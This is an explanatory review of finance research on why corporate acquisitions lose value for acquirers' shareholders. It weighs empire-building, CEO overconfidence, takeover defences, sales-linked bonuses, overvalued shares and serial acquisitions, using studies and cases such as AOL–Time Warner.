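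Chief executives might also keep their options because they know something good about the firm that investors don't. Malmendier and Tate calculated what late exercisers would have earned by using their options one to five years earlier and putting the proceeds in a broad stock index. On average, waiting brought no advantage. Late exercisers' tendency to make more acquisitions was statistically significant only among those who had lost money by waiting, although the difference between them and those who had gained could be due to chance. A taste for risk might also explain late exercise, but not why late exercisers were especially likely to buy firms in unrelated industries, which tends to reduce risk. Malmendier and Tate found similar results when they instead classified chief executives by whether newspapers described them as confident and optimistic or as cautious and frugal. They acknowledge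 that these executives could be called unskilled, but argue that "overconfident" is a better description because the executives' errors consistently run in the same direction.

Overconfidence also makes acquisitions by cash-rich firms weaker evidence of empire-building. Overconfident managers think investors undervalue their firm, so they dislike issuing new shares or borrowing on the terms available. They should be most willing to make acquisitions when the firm already has enough cash to pay for them, which is also when Jensen's theory predicts the most waste. In cash-rich firms, late exercisers' odds of making an acquisition were about twice those of other chief executives. In the remaining firms, their odds were 1.55 times as high, but the difference between the two ratios isn't statistically significant.

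Another objection is that some firms may both attract confident chief executives and have more reasons to buy other firms. *Shocks to CEO Overconfidence and the Deflation of Hubris in Acquisitions* (Wintoki and Xi, 2022) addressed this by following the same chief executives over time, including after another firm unexpectedly fired a chief executive they knew socially or professionally. In the following year, the number of their acquisition bids fell by 31% and the value of their deals by 57%, relative to the average firm. Their announcement returns improved, and they became less likely to hold on to valuable options.

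Wintoki and Xi conclude that the firing had reduced the chief executives' overconfidence. But it also reminded them that they could lose their own jobs, which would restrain an empire-builder just as well. Fear of dismissal could even explain the change in option holdings, because someone who expects to leave soon has less reason to stay invested. The study is good evidence that the link between chief executives and acquisitions doesn't come only from which firms hire them, but much weaker evidence that overconfidence is the reason for it.

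### Do acquirers offer more than they should?

De Bodt and colleagues avoided the problem of measuring personality by testing the bids themselves. An acquirer that wants to maximize its expected profit faces a trade-off:

Expected profit = q × π − (1 − q) × c

Here q is the chance that the bid succeeds, π is the acquirer's profit if it does, and c is the cost of failure. A higher premium raises q but lowers π. At the best premium these two effects cancel, so a slightly higher or lower offer would barely change expected profit.

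Suppose an acquirer has a 90% chance of completing a deal that would earn it $100 million, and failure costs nothing. Its expected profit is $90 million. If raising the offer by $10 million increases the chance of success to 92%, its expected profit falls to $82.8 million. The higher offer is an overbid, even though the acquirer still expects to make money and its share price might well rise. The test can therefore detect overbidding that announcement returns would miss.

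Across their 1,935 deals, the researchers estimated how a higher premium affected both the acquirer's announcement return and the chance of success. The two effects did not cancel out, and they concluded that acquirers on average bid too much. The result held when they allowed for cautious chief executives and when they kept only deals whose announcements seemed to reveal little about the acquirer itself. The main uncertainty is the chance of success, which nobody can observe directly and which they had to estimate from each deal's characteristics. However, they designed the test so that an imprecise estimate would make overbidding harder to find.

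They then looked for causes of overbidding and linked it to conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders. They also found some more indirect evidence that acquirers don't fully allow for the winner's curse. Roll had proposed thirty years earlier that hubris alone might explain takeovers, but this study, which he co-wrote, also linked overbidding to managers' self-interest.

Empire-building and overconfidence call for different remedies. Paying chief executives largely in shares makes empire-builders bear more of the cost of a bad deal, so it should discourage them. It does much less to restrain overconfident chief executives, who expect the deal to make their shares more valuable. They need someone who can challenge the valuation before they make an offer.

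## Which acquisitions suggest that managers are buying growth for themselves?

Acquisitions look most like empire-building when the acquirer's managers gain from a larger firm and the deal adds little value for shareholders. Executives whose bonuses depend on sales provide the clearest evidence. They make more acquisitions than other executives, mostly small ones that could help them reach their sales targets, and investors react worse to their deals. Studies have also found larger losses at firms with spare cash or strong takeover defences, but later work disputes both results.

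Researchers cannot observe a manager's motive, so they compare deals made under different conditions. Bad luck is the easiest other explanation to rule out, because an announcement return reflects what investors expect that day and isn't affected by a recession that ruins the merger two years later. Honest mistakes are harder to rule out. If managers are misjudging targets, they should do so about as often when they gain little from running a larger company as when they gain a lot. Self-interested purchases should instead be most common where managers have the most freedom or the most to gain. Comparing managers by their freedom is the weaker test, because a board that fails to question a self-serving purchase will probably not question an overconfident one either.

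Empire-building, hubris, payment in overvalued shares and synergy are competing explanations for acquisitions. They make different predictions, although several can apply to the same deal.

| Explanation | Acquirer's return | Combined return | Where acquirers should lose most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empire-building | Negative | Negative, or lower than in other deals | Firms with spare cash, weak oversight or pay that rises with size |
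| Hubris | Negative | About zero | Firms with overconfident managers, even if they own many shares |
| Overvalued shares | Negative when the acquirer pays with shares | Lower, because investors mark down the acquirer | Highly valued firms that pay with shares |
| Synergy | Zero or positive | Positive | No particular group |

### Diversification, growth and poor records

In *Do Managerial Objectives Drive Bad Acquisitions?*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) tested whether acquirers lose most on deals that managers have personal reasons to like. They compared announcement returns across 326 American acquisitions from 1975 to 1987. Returns were lower, and mostly negative, when the acquirer diversified, when the target was growing rapidly, and when the acquirer's managers had performed poorly before the deal.

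Buying unrelated businesses makes a manager's position safer. Shareholders can spread their risk by owning many firms, but a manager's job and much of the manager's wealth depend on one. A manager can also use an acquisition to become harder to dismiss. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe how managers invest in assets that suit their own skills, which makes replacing them costly and lets them demand higher pay and more control over strategy.

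The result for fast-growing targets bears most directly on whether managers buy growth for its own sake. Suppose a firm with sales of $1 billion, growing by 2% a year, buys a firm with sales of $200 million, growing by 20%. The acquirer's sales rise by a fifth, and the combined firm grows by 5% a year, although neither business is growing any faster than before. Its managers have more people to promote and no longer run a slow-growing company. The shareholders gain nothing from the higher growth rate, since they could have bought the target's shares themselves without paying a premium.

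The lower returns suggest that acquirers paid more for this growth than investors thought it was worth, but they don't suggest that managers knew this. Most of a fast-growing firm's value lies in future profits, so potential buyers will disagree widely about its worth, and the winner's curse should be more severe. Investors may also have taken the purchase as a sign that the acquirer's own business had stopped growing. Either explanation could account for the lower returns even if managers weren't acting in their own interest.

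An acquirer's poor past performance is also ambiguous evidence of motive. Managers with bad results may look for a new business to save their jobs, or they may choose targets as badly as they run their firms. *Managerial Performance, Tobin's Q, and the Gains from Successful Tender Offers* (Lang, Stulz and Walkling, 1989) found that the total gain was highest when well-managed firms bought poorly managed ones. It judged management by Tobin's q, which compares a firm's market value with the cost or book value of its assets. Differences in ability would explain that pattern just as well as differences in motive.

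### Spare cash and few good projects

Jensen's theory predicts the worst acquisitions at firms that have spare cash but few good projects. Lang, Stulz and Walkling (1991), in *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis*, tested this on successful tender offers, again using Tobin's q, this time as a sign of a firm's investment opportunities. Among acquirers with a low q, those with more cash flow had significantly lower announcement returns, but cash flow made no significant difference among acquirers with a high q. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers measured cash flow in other ways and controlled for features of the acquirer and the contest.

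This is better evidence for Jensen's theory than a simple link between cash and losses would be. But it doesn't rule out overconfidence, because overconfident managers also prefer to buy when the firm has cash.

Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, looked at accumulated cash instead of yearly cash flow in 487 acquisitions from 1977 to 1993. Cash-rich firms were more likely than others to attempt acquisitions, and when they announced a deal they lost seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held.

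Cash-rich firms were also more likely to diversify, and their targets were less likely to attract other bidders. This makes it harder to blame the losses on bidding wars and suggests that other potential buyers saw little to gain. Operating performance declined abnormally after the mergers. Oler (2007), in *Does acquirer cash level predict post-acquisition returns?*, also found that acquirers with more cash had lower share and operating returns after their acquisitions. Investors had apparently reacted too mildly to the announcements.

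The main challenge to this evidence concerns how acquirers pay. If spare cash tempts managers into wasteful deals, the losses should appear when they spend it. Lie and Liu (2018), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, found instead that acquirers with more cash had lower announcement returns only when they paid at least partly in shares. Acquirers that paid this way also showed signs of being overvalued, especially those with excess cash. Issuing shares despite holding plenty of cash strongly suggests to investors that managers consider the shares overpriced.

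Lie and Liu conclude that their results contradict the common belief that cash leads to value-destroying acquisitions. Overvaluation explains the announcement returns they observed well, but it doesn't directly explain why operating performance fell after the mergers in Harford's older sample. Both studies may be right about their own periods, since governance reforms and closer scrutiny of cash hoarding may have made it harder for managers to waste cash.

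Some evidence also supports debt, the remedy that Jensen proposed. Mitchell (1991), in *The Value of Corporate Takeovers*, summarizes research in which the share prices of heavily indebted acquirers were more likely to rise when they announced a deal. He cautions that managers who already make good decisions may find it easier to borrow, so lenders may not be the cause.

### Managers who are hard to remove

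The managers of a poorly run listed firm risk losing their jobs if someone buys it, but many firms have adopted defences that reduce this risk. A staggered board, for example, lets shareholders replace only some of the directors each year, so a hostile buyer has to wait to gain control. If such antitakeover provisions free managers from discipline, better-defended firms should make worse acquisitions.

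*Corporate Governance and Acquirer Returns* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2005; journal version 2007) examines 3,333 acquisitions by 1,268 American firms from 1990 to 2003. Each additional antitakeover provision an acquirer had, out of a possible 24, was associated with a five-day announcement return about 0.11 percentage points lower, after controlling for the type of target, the form of payment and other characteristics. The most and least protected firms differed by about ten provisions, which corresponds to a difference in returns of roughly one percentage point, while the average return in the sample was only +0.2%.

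Sokolyk notes in *The Effects of Anti-takeover Provisions on Acquisition Targets* that critics object to such counts because they lump powerful and weak defences together. Masulis and colleagues therefore also counted only six provisions that legal scholars consider especially important, including staggered boards. Each of the six was associated with a return 0.33 points lower. A staggered board alone was associated with a return 0.52 points lower, or a loss of almost $30 million for the average acquirer.

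Managers who plan bad acquisitions might adopt defences first, which would reverse cause and effect. Masulis and colleagues checked this by looking separately at firms that went public before 1990, which had probably adopted most of their defences before the deals in the sample. The result held for these firms. It also held when they controlled for the firm's earlier operating performance, in case bad managers both adopt more defences and choose worse targets.

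Firms in competitive industries made better acquisitions, as did firms whose chief executive did not also chair the board. Both findings fit the idea that managers waste more when they have more freedom. Other results from the same study fit it less well. Free cash flow had no significant effect on returns, although the regressions did not separate out firms with few good projects. Diversifying deals did only slightly worse than others, and the difference could be due to chance. Returns also did not vary with how much of the chief executive's wealth or pay depended on the share price, although executives with more at stake should be less willing to make deals that hurt it.

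In *The sources of value destruction in acquisitions by entrenched managers*, Harford, Humphery-Jenner and Powell (2012) investigated how managers with strong protection lose money on acquisitions. They extended the sample to 3,935 deals from 1990 to 2005. They classified acquirers as strongly protected if they had at least ten of the 24 provisions, and weakly protected if they had fewer than ten and no staggered board.

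| Average result, except where stated | Strongly protected acquirers | Weakly protected acquirers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement return, all deals | −0.04% | +0.84% |
| Announcement return, private targets | +0.48% | +1.44% |
| Private targets as a share of deals | 32% | 39% |
| Median premium over the price three days earlier | 38.5% | 44.4% |
| Combined return | +0.11% | +1.68% |

Strongly protected managers bought fewer private firms, the type of target on which acquirers usually gain, and earned less on the ones they did buy. They paid lower premiums for listed targets, but their deals created so little value that even these premiums were too high. Simple hubris doesn't predict this combination, because an overconfident manager should offer a high price. A manager who cares more about completing a deal than about its value might well choose a poor target, but Harford and colleagues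 acknowledge that low synergies may also reflect a lack of skill.

The form of payment is another clue to motive, since paying with shares can bring in a large shareholder who monitors the managers. Strongly protected managers were less likely to pay with shares when the target was a private firm, or a listed firm with a shareholder who owned at least 5%. They may have wanted to avoid scrutiny, although Harford and colleagues say they cannot prove it.

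Harford and colleagues reasoned that investors learn most about an acquirer's own prospects from its first acquisition, so they repeated the analysis without first deals and reached the same conclusions. They also compared acquirers' operating profits, as a percentage of assets, with those of other firms in the industry. From before the merger to the three years after it, this measure fell by 1.25 points for strongly protected acquirers and 0.49 points for weakly protected ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they controlled for performance in the year before the merger, weakly protected acquirers did significantly better afterwards, by 1.4 to 1.7 points.

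A more serious problem is that firms choose their own takeover defences. Carline and Gogineni (2021), in *Antitakeover provisions and investment in mergers and acquisitions*, found that firms that later made acquisitions had been more likely to add a defence. A firm planning a deal might, for instance, expect to become a takeover target itself. A simple comparison of well-defended and poorly defended acquirers would then mix the effect of the defences with the reasons for adopting them.

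Carline and Gogineni tried to isolate the effect with instrumental variables. They predicted each firm's defences from those that large groups of other firms had used several years earlier. The method works only if those earlier defences had no other influence on the quality of the acquirer's deals. That should hold because the other firms were only distantly connected to the acquirer and were not linked to it by industry or state of incorporation.

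In American data from 1993 to 2012, using the actual number of takeover defences gave results much like those of earlier studies, but using the predicted number gave the opposite results. Firms with more predicted defences made fewer acquisitions, and investors reacted better to the ones they made, though only when the deal kept the acquirer focused on its main industry. Carline and Gogineni suggest that job security encourages cautious managers to take worthwhile risks. On this view, defences reduce a different conflict of interest, between shareholders who can spread their risk and managers who can't.

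The reversal depends on the choice of instrument. When Carline and Gogineni instead predicted defences from the average among other firms incorporated in the same state, as an earlier study had done, their results again resembled those from the actual number of defences. They have good reasons to prefer their own method, but the direction of the effect remains uncertain. *Do Poorly Governed Acquirers Transfer Wealth to Targets in Cross-Border Acquisitions?* reports that the original pattern also fails to hold abroad, where American acquirers with more defences had higher announcement returns even though the targets' shareholders gained more. Takeover defences are therefore weak evidence that a particular acquirer is building an empire.

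### What managers gain from a deal

Studies have found that managers often gain from acquisitions that hurt their shareholders. Richard Bliss and Richard Rosen found in 2001 that bank chief executives' pay generally rose after a merger, mainly because larger banks pay more, and usually rose even if the acquirer's share price had fallen. Jarrad Harford and Kai Li reported in 2007 that in about three-quarters of mergers that left the acquirer's shareholders worse off, its chief executive was still better off.

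Some boards also pay executives a bonus for completing an acquisition. Yaniv Grinstein and Paul Hribar found in 2004 that more powerful chief executives were more likely to receive these bonuses, but that the bonuses were unrelated to how well the deal performed. A board might reasonably pay for the extra work of a merger, but it is harder to explain why it would pay the same for good and bad deals.

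Managers may gain prestige as well as money from acquisitions. Chicago Booth's *Building an Empire* describes a study that tracked chief executives' seats on other firms' boards. Of 131 who made acquisitions, 41% gained at least one seat and 19% lost one. Of 215 who made none, 27% gained a seat and 31% lost one. Preliminary results also suggested that acquirers' chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs, after the researchers allowed for other aspects of the firm's performance.

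These benefits give managers a reason to make acquisitions, but they don't show that managers acted on it. Managers of larger firms may deserve higher pay, and able executives may receive more board invitations whether or not they buy anything. A better test would use a reward that the manager's contract had already tied directly to firm size when the deal was made.

### Bonuses for a larger firm

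In *Growth-promoting Bonuses and Mergers and Acquisitions*, Bakke, Kronlund and colleagues (2025) studied about 5,000 deals by roughly 1,200 of the largest listed American firms from 2007 to 2017. At any given time, about a third of top executives had a bonus that depended on the firm's size, and 96% of these bonuses were for reaching a sales target. Fewer than 3% of the contracts required the growth to come from the firm's existing business, so executives could usually count sales gained through acquisitions toward the target.

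Firms in which all the top executives had such bonuses were 4.4 percentage points more likely to make an acquisition in a given year than firms in which none did. The average likelihood was 21%, so this is an increase of about a fifth. Bonuses tied to earnings had little connection with acquisitions.

The additional deals by executives with growth bonuses were mainly for companies worth less than 2% of the acquirer. Deals that small can make a difference when a sales goal calls for growth in the low or middle single digits. These executives were no more likely than others to make very large acquisitions. This pattern is evidence that the bonuses aren't just a sign of a board that wants growth and so approves more deals, because such a board should want acquisitions of every size.

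The timing of deals also fits the bonuses. An acquirer can count a target's sales only from the day the deal closes, so a purchase late in the financial year adds little to that year's sales. Firms with growth bonuses were 8% less likely than others to complete a deal in the final quarter, and they completed purchases of listed targets about 27 days faster.

Bakke and colleagues then used changes in the dollar's value as a natural experiment. When the dollar weakens, an American exporter's foreign sales are worth more in dollars, so its executives can reach a sales target without selling more. In years when the dollar fell by at least 5%, exporters with growth bonuses cut back on acquisitions relative to exporters without the bonuses and to non-exporters with them. A general taste for growth would not explain why executives bought less just when their targets became easier to reach. Overconfidence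 doesn't explain it either, unless a weaker dollar made only these executives less confident.

Investors reacted worse to deals made by firms with growth bonuses, whose announcement returns averaged −0.21%, compared with +0.64% for other acquirers. Once the researchers controlled for firm and deal characteristics, acquirers with growth bonuses did not pay significantly higher premiums, but the combined returns of acquirer and target were significantly lower. These acquirers seem to have lost money mostly by choosing targets with few synergies, as the strongly protected managers in Harford and colleagues' study did.

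Executives could still make a net gain. Among firms that would otherwise have missed a bonus threshold by 5% or less, about 30% passed it with the help of acquired sales. Acquisitions raised the average payout by about $212,000 per bonus grant, while the fall in the share price cost the executive about $18,000 on shares and options. A return of −0.21% costs the shareholders of a $10 billion acquirer $21 million.

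Bakke and colleagues give the example of the drug company AbbVie, which bought Pharmacyclics for $21 billion in 2015. AbbVie's chief executive had a $1.8 million bonus that depended partly on revenue, and the company narrowly reached its revenue target only because of the acquired sales. Its shares fell by about 4% when it announced the deal. The example shows how the bonuses work, but $1.8 million is unlikely to have been the main reason for a $21 billion purchase, and the deal was far larger than those that growth bonuses appear to encourage.

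The comparison of losses, like nearly all tests of empire-building, relies on announcement returns, and some researchers dispute that these measure the quality of a deal. The evidence on the size and timing of acquisitions doesn't depend on share prices. It shows that executives acquire companies to add sales when their pay depends on sales, which is a narrower motive than a general desire to run a bigger firm. Boards therefore share the blame, because they wrote the pay contracts.

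Boards seem slow to correct the problem. Boards that didn't offer growth bonuses were more likely to introduce them after investors welcomed an acquisition, but those that already offered them were no more likely to drop them after a bad one. Bakke and colleagues recommend excluding acquired sales from bonus targets, so that executives still have a reason to expand the existing business but can't earn the bonus by buying another company.

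## Why did a few very large deals cause most of the losses?

From 1998 to 2001, shareholders of American acquirers lost a net $240 billion on the news of their firms' acquisitions. Losses on just 87 of the 4,136 deals added up to more than that. The acquirers in these 87 deals were large and unusually highly valued, and they paid mostly with their own shares. Investors seem to have decided that many of these firms were worth less than previously thought, so the losses probably overstate the harm the deals did.

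### The losses of 1998–2001

The figures come from *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, in which Moeller and colleagues added up the changes in acquirers' market values over the three days around each announcement, in 2001 dollars. The total loss came to 12 cents per dollar spent on acquisitions. In all of the 1980s, acquirers' shareholders lost only $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar spent, and from 1991 to 1997 they gained $24 billion.

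The average announcement return in 1998–2001 was nevertheless positive, at +0.69%, because a small firm's gain counts as much in the average as a large firm's loss. In about 2% of the deals, the acquirer's shareholders lost more than $1 billion. These acquirers had an average market value of $49 billion and an average announcement return of −10.6%. The median acquirer in the other deals had a market value of $383 million.

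Without the 87 large-loss deals, acquirers' shareholders would have gained $157 billion, but that figure excludes the worst deals and still includes the best. Moeller and colleagues also report how many deals gained more than $1 billion, and their figures imply the following breakdown.

| Deals from 1998 to 2001 | Number | Total dollar return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost more than $1 billion | 87 | −$397 billion |
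| Gained more than $1 billion | About 56 | About +$161 billion |
| All others | About 3,990 | About −$4 billion |
| Total | 4,136 | −$240 billion |

Ordinary deals therefore roughly broke even. These years differed from earlier ones because billion-dollar losses were both larger and more common than billion-dollar gains. Between 1980 and 1997, there were 23 such gains and 17 such losses. More than half of the $397 billion came from 38 deals in 2000, the year the boom in technology shares ended.

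Because the total depends on so few deals, chance or unrelated news could explain much of it. Moeller and colleagues searched news reports for other announcements by the 87 acquirers. When they dropped every deal that coincided with possible bad news and kept those that coincided with good news, the remaining loss was still more than $300 billion. Falling industry stock prices also explained little of the loss, since similar firms had an average abnormal return of only −0.55% over the same days.

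### Why the share prices fell so far

In the large-loss deals for listed targets, the combined value of the acquirer and target fell by more than 7% on average, or $212 billion in total. Overpayment alone can't explain this fall, because it would only have moved money from the acquirers' shareholders to the targets'. The losses were also unusually large even for purchases by very large firms. Moeller and colleagues used deals from 1980 to 1997 to predict the returns from features such as the acquirer's size, the type of target and the form of payment, and the predictions accounted for at most a fifth of the average fall.

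Investors may have expected negative synergies, meaning that the two businesses would be worth less together than apart. They may also have lowered their estimate of what the acquirer's existing business was worth. The loss per dollar spent gives some idea of which mattered more. An acquirer that pays $1 billion in cash for a worthless company loses $1 billion. It can lose more only if the purchase damages its existing business, or if investors decide that business is worth less than they had thought. In the 87 deals, acquirers lost an average of $2.31 per dollar spent, which Moeller and colleagues take as a sign that investors were revaluing the acquirers.

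The $2.31 figure exaggerates the typical loss, because a small purchase by a huge firm can produce an enormous ratio. If a firm worth $100 billion falls by 3% after buying a $200 million company, it loses $15 per dollar spent. The median loss was 73 cents, and the 87 deals together lost about 46 cents per dollar. Even 46 cents is more than a cash deal with no synergies should cost the acquirer. Such a deal costs only the premium, which is about 30 cents per dollar at the 42% average that de Bodt and colleagues report. The deals themselves could account for the other 16 cents or so only if investors expected them to do serious damage.

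Cancelled deals offer a more direct test. When an acquirer withdraws its offer, its share price should recover if investors had expected the deal to destroy value, but stay down if they had learned something bad about the acquirer. Moeller and colleagues found only six withdrawn offers with losses above $1 billion. Two withdrawals brought a recovery about as large as the original fall, three had no clear effect, and one led to a further large fall. Each explanation probably applies to some deals.

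Jensen (2004), in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, linked overvalued shares to acquisitions. He considered a firm overvalued if only luck would let it perform well enough to justify its share price. Its managers can admit this and watch the price fall, or they can try to keep up the appearance of growth. Acquisitions add growth quickly, and overpriced shares make them easy to pay for. Jensen's example is the Canadian telecoms manufacturer Nortel, which bought 19 companies between 1997 and 2001 for more than $33 billion, paying for many of them with shares. It later wrote off most of these purchases and shut them down.

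This theory fits the large-loss acquirers better than Jensen's earlier one about free cash flow. Relative to their assets, these firms held about as much cash as other acquirers and had no more cash flow, but their median Tobin's q was 3.2, compared with 1.5 for the others. Overvaluation also weakens the usual checks on managers. Nobody can profit from buying an overvalued firm and bringing its price down to a realistic level, and paying managers in shares gives them another reason to keep the price up.

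Moeller and colleagues' evidence partly supports the idea that these firms had run out of good acquisitions. In the two years before a firm's first large-loss deal, investors had usually welcomed its other acquisitions, with total gains of $20 billion across all the firms. In the two years afterwards, further acquisitions lost $110 billion. But some of this contrast comes from the method, which divides each firm's deals at its first loss of more than $1 billion in the period, so within that period only the later deals could include other losses that large.

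High valuations also mean that some of the losses may not be destroyed value. Jensen guessed that the energy company Enron was really worth about $30 billion when its market value peaked at $70 billion. Investors would have corrected the extra $40 billion sooner or later, so only damage to the remaining $30 billion counts as destroyed value. Similarly, when an acquisition makes investors notice that the acquirer is overvalued, the part of the loss that corrects the overvaluation doesn't count.

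The large-loss acquirers' shares continued to fall after the announcements. A portfolio that added each firm after its large-loss deal lost about 53% from January 1998 to the end of 2002, compared with 14% for similar firms. This suggests the firms were still overvalued after the initial fall, although the evidence comes from a single boom and bust.

### AOL and Time Warner

In January 2000, the internet provider America Online (AOL) agreed to buy Time Warner, whose businesses included magazines, film studios, cable television and the news channel CNN. It was then the largest merger in history. Johnson (2000) reported in *That's AOL folks…* that Time Warner's shareholders would receive 1.5 shares in the merged company for each share they owned, and AOL's would receive one. AOL's shareholders would own 55% of the merged company, although Time Warner would initially provide about 70% of its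 profits.

At AOL's last share price before the announcement, $73.75, the offer was worth about $110 per Time Warner share, a 71% premium over the market price of $64.75. Time Warner's shares closed up 39% on the first day, while AOL's fell only 2.5% (Taulli 2000, *AOL + Time Warner*). Over three days, AOL's shares fell 17.5% (Savor and Lu 2012, *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?*). That is a loss of about $29 billion, or 17 cents per dollar of the offer.

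The merged company wrote down its assets by $99 billion in 2002, after new accounting rules on goodwill took effect (PBS, 2003). Most of this was goodwill impairment, a charge recorded when an acquired business is worth less than the acquirer paid. Because AOL had paid for Time Warner with shares at technology-boom prices, the write-downs don't mean that it wasted $99 billion of its shareholders' money. An analyst quoted by CNN/Money (2003) said the charge showed that AOL had used highly inflated shares to buy hard assets.

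Time Warner's shareholders did badly out of the exchange. Sloan (2011), in *Want to see real currency swings?*, calculated that what they had received for each original share was worth $28.71 by February 2011. Only $1.93 of that came from AOL, as the company had split up again by then.

| Value in February 2011 | With the merger | If the firms had stayed apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One original AOL share | About $19 | About $2 |
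| One original Time Warner share | About $29 | About $60 |

The estimate ignores dividends and share buybacks, and it assumes that the merger did not change how well either business performed. Jensen (2004), in *The Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, agreed that AOL had acquired real assets cheaply, but he argued that combining the firms destroyed value and that AOL could have gained access to Time Warner's cable network through a contract instead. The deal may therefore have been wasteful overall and still have left AOL's long-term shareholders far better off than without it.

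It is hard to call this empire-building in the usual sense. AOL's chief executive, Steve Case, became chairman of the merged company and let Time Warner's Gerald Levin run it, an odd choice for someone who mainly wants a larger firm to manage. Shleifer and Vishny (2003), in *Stock market driven acquisitions*, argue that AOL's managers wanted to exchange overvalued shares for hard assets before their price fell. They add that managers of many technology acquirers owned large stakes in their firms, which makes it less likely that they were serving themselves at shareholders' expense.

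The timing fits this account only loosely. Case said he first approached Levin in October 1999, when AOL shares cost $40, according to *AOL Time Warner* (Barth and Stockton 2001). They reached $95 in December and had dropped to $73 shortly before the announcement. The high share price made the terms possible, but Case's interest in the merger began before most of that rise.

### Paying with overpriced shares

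In Shleifer and Vishny's model, an acquisition can lower the acquirer's share price and still benefit its long-term shareholders. The model assumes that investors misprice firms, that managers know this, and that mergers create no real synergies. Suppose an acquirer and a target are each really worth $100 million, but the market values the acquirer at $300 million and the target at $120 million. The acquirer offers shares worth $150 million, a 25% premium, and investors value the merged firm at $400 million. The target's shareholders receive 150/400, or 37.5%, of the merged firm.

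| Value of holdings | Acquirer's shareholders | Target's shareholders | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the announcement | $300 million | $120 million | $420 million |
| Just after the announcement | $250 million | $150 million | $400 million |
| In the long run, with the merger | $125 million | $75 million | $200 million |
| In the long run, without it | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |

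The acquirer's shareholders end up $25 million richer than they would have been without the deal, at the expense of the target's shareholders. This is despite a 17% fall in the acquirer's share price on the news and a fall in the combined value, which would normally look like evidence of a wasteful deal. In the model, the acquirer's shareholders gain in this way whenever the acquirer pays less for each unit of the target's assets than investors think those assets are worth inside the merged firm.

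The target's shareholders can still profit if they sell the acquirer's shares before the price falls. The target's managers may accept because they want to retire and cash out, or because the acquirer offers them money or a good job. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of Time Warner's managers, who kept top positions. An overvalued acquirer could instead sell new shares and keep the cash, but this might alert investors to the overvaluation. An acquisition adds to earnings, which helps to justify the acquirer's share price.

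To test the theory, researchers need to know what would have happened to acquirers without their deals. Savor and Lu looked at bids from 1978 to 2003 that failed because of regulators, rival offers or unexpected problems at the target. Acquirers that completed purchases with shares had an average abnormal return of −13% over the three years from the announcement. The 72 that bid with shares and failed averaged −44%. Returns after completed and failed cash bids did not differ significantly, as the theory predicts.

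Investors generally welcomed the end of bids made with shares, which suggests that they didn't see the failure as a bad sign about the acquirer or its industry. Yet the acquirers' shares did poorly afterwards. Savor and Lu give the example of the telecoms company WorldCom, whose shares rose by 10.7% when it abandoned its bid for Sprint in 2000. Within two years, an accounting scandal had made its shares worthless.

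The 31-point difference may include gains from synergies as well as the advantage of paying with overpriced shares. Savor and Lu estimated that owning a stand-in for the target, without any synergies, would have improved the returns of acquirers whose bids failed by about 12 points over three years. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 72 failed bids.

Eckbo, Makaew and Thorburn (2025), in *Are Bidder-Initiated Takeovers Opportunistic?*, find little sign that acquirers exploit overpriced shares. They studied 2,968 takeovers of listed American firms from 2000 to 2020 and read the merger filings to see who started the talks. Acquirers did in 57% of cases. An acquirer that wants to pay with temporarily overpriced shares should start the talks itself, so that it can choose the moment. But acquirers that started the talks paid 36% of the price in shares, compared with 49% when the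 target started them.

Acquirers also have an honest reason to pay with shares because shares, unlike cash, make the sellers bear part of the loss if the target is hiding problems. To distinguish this motive from opportunism, Eckbo and colleagues looked at how much each target was likely to know about the acquirer. A well-informed target should be harder to fool with overpriced shares, but acquirers were more likely to pay with shares when the two firms had similar products or were close together, or when the acquirer had recently published details of a share issue. This was equally true whoever had started the talks.

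They also used a model to estimate how often an overvalued acquirer beats a rival that could have made better use of the target. The estimates were 6.3% of deals where the acquirer started the talks and 7.4% where the target did. The average loss of synergies was only about 0.6% of the target's value. When firms announced takeovers, the share prices of similar companies rose by 0.7%, which does not suggest that investors saw the deals as a sign that the industry was overvalued.

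These results show that overpriced shares are not a common reason for takeovers, but overpricing could still have caused the 1998–2001 losses. Large-loss deals were only about 2% of all deals in those years, so a rare motive could account for a large part of the losses. Most of the sample also dates from after the technology boom. And well-informed targets would reject overpriced shares only if their managers were trying to get the best price. In Shleifer and Vishny's account, the target's managers may know that the shares are overpriced and accept them anyway.

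## Do frequent acquirers do worse with each deal?

On average, a firm's announcement returns fall as it makes more acquisitions. Success may make chief executives overconfident, or firms may run out of good targets. Investors may also come to expect the deals and price them in before they are announced, which appears to explain much of the decline. This anticipation also makes empire-builders harder to spot, because the share price of a firm that regularly makes bad acquisitions may barely move when it announces another.

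### How returns change from deal to deal

A serial acquirer is a firm that makes several acquisitions within a few years, but studies set the threshold differently. Fuller and colleagues required five purchases within three years. *Why Are Serial Acquirers Different in the US?* (Karolyi, Liao and Loureiro, 2025) uses a threshold as low as two purchases in three years, which 41% of the acquirers in its worldwide sample meet. American serial acquirers earned an average of 2.1% over the 11 days around an announcement, compared with 3.2% for all American acquirers. Frequent acquirers might do worse from their first deal, so this comparison doesn't show that their returns decline from one deal to the next.

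Fuller and colleagues compared early and late deals by the same firms.

| Target | First deal | Fifth and later deals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed firm | −0.88% | −1.73% |
| Private firm | +3.22% | +0.72% |
| Subsidiary | +3.64% | +1.57% |
| All targets | +2.74% | +0.52% |

Returns fell for every type of target, though the sample includes only 65 first purchases of listed firms, too few for a reliable average. These acquirers also grew quickly. Their purchases totalled, on average, 6.5 times the acquirer's value before its first purchase, so a target of a given size had less and less effect on the share price. But this doesn't explain the whole decline. After controlling for relative size, payment and other characteristics, Fuller and colleagues still found that fifth and later purchases of private firms and subsidiaries earned about 2 percentage points less than the second to fourth.

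They suggest that firms buying in a hurry either pay too much or find fewer synergies. As a check, they looked at 292 cases in which a firm announced the purchase of two or more private companies on the same day. Acquirers earned an average of 2.77% on each group as a whole, which is less per target than they earned on private firms bought one at a time.

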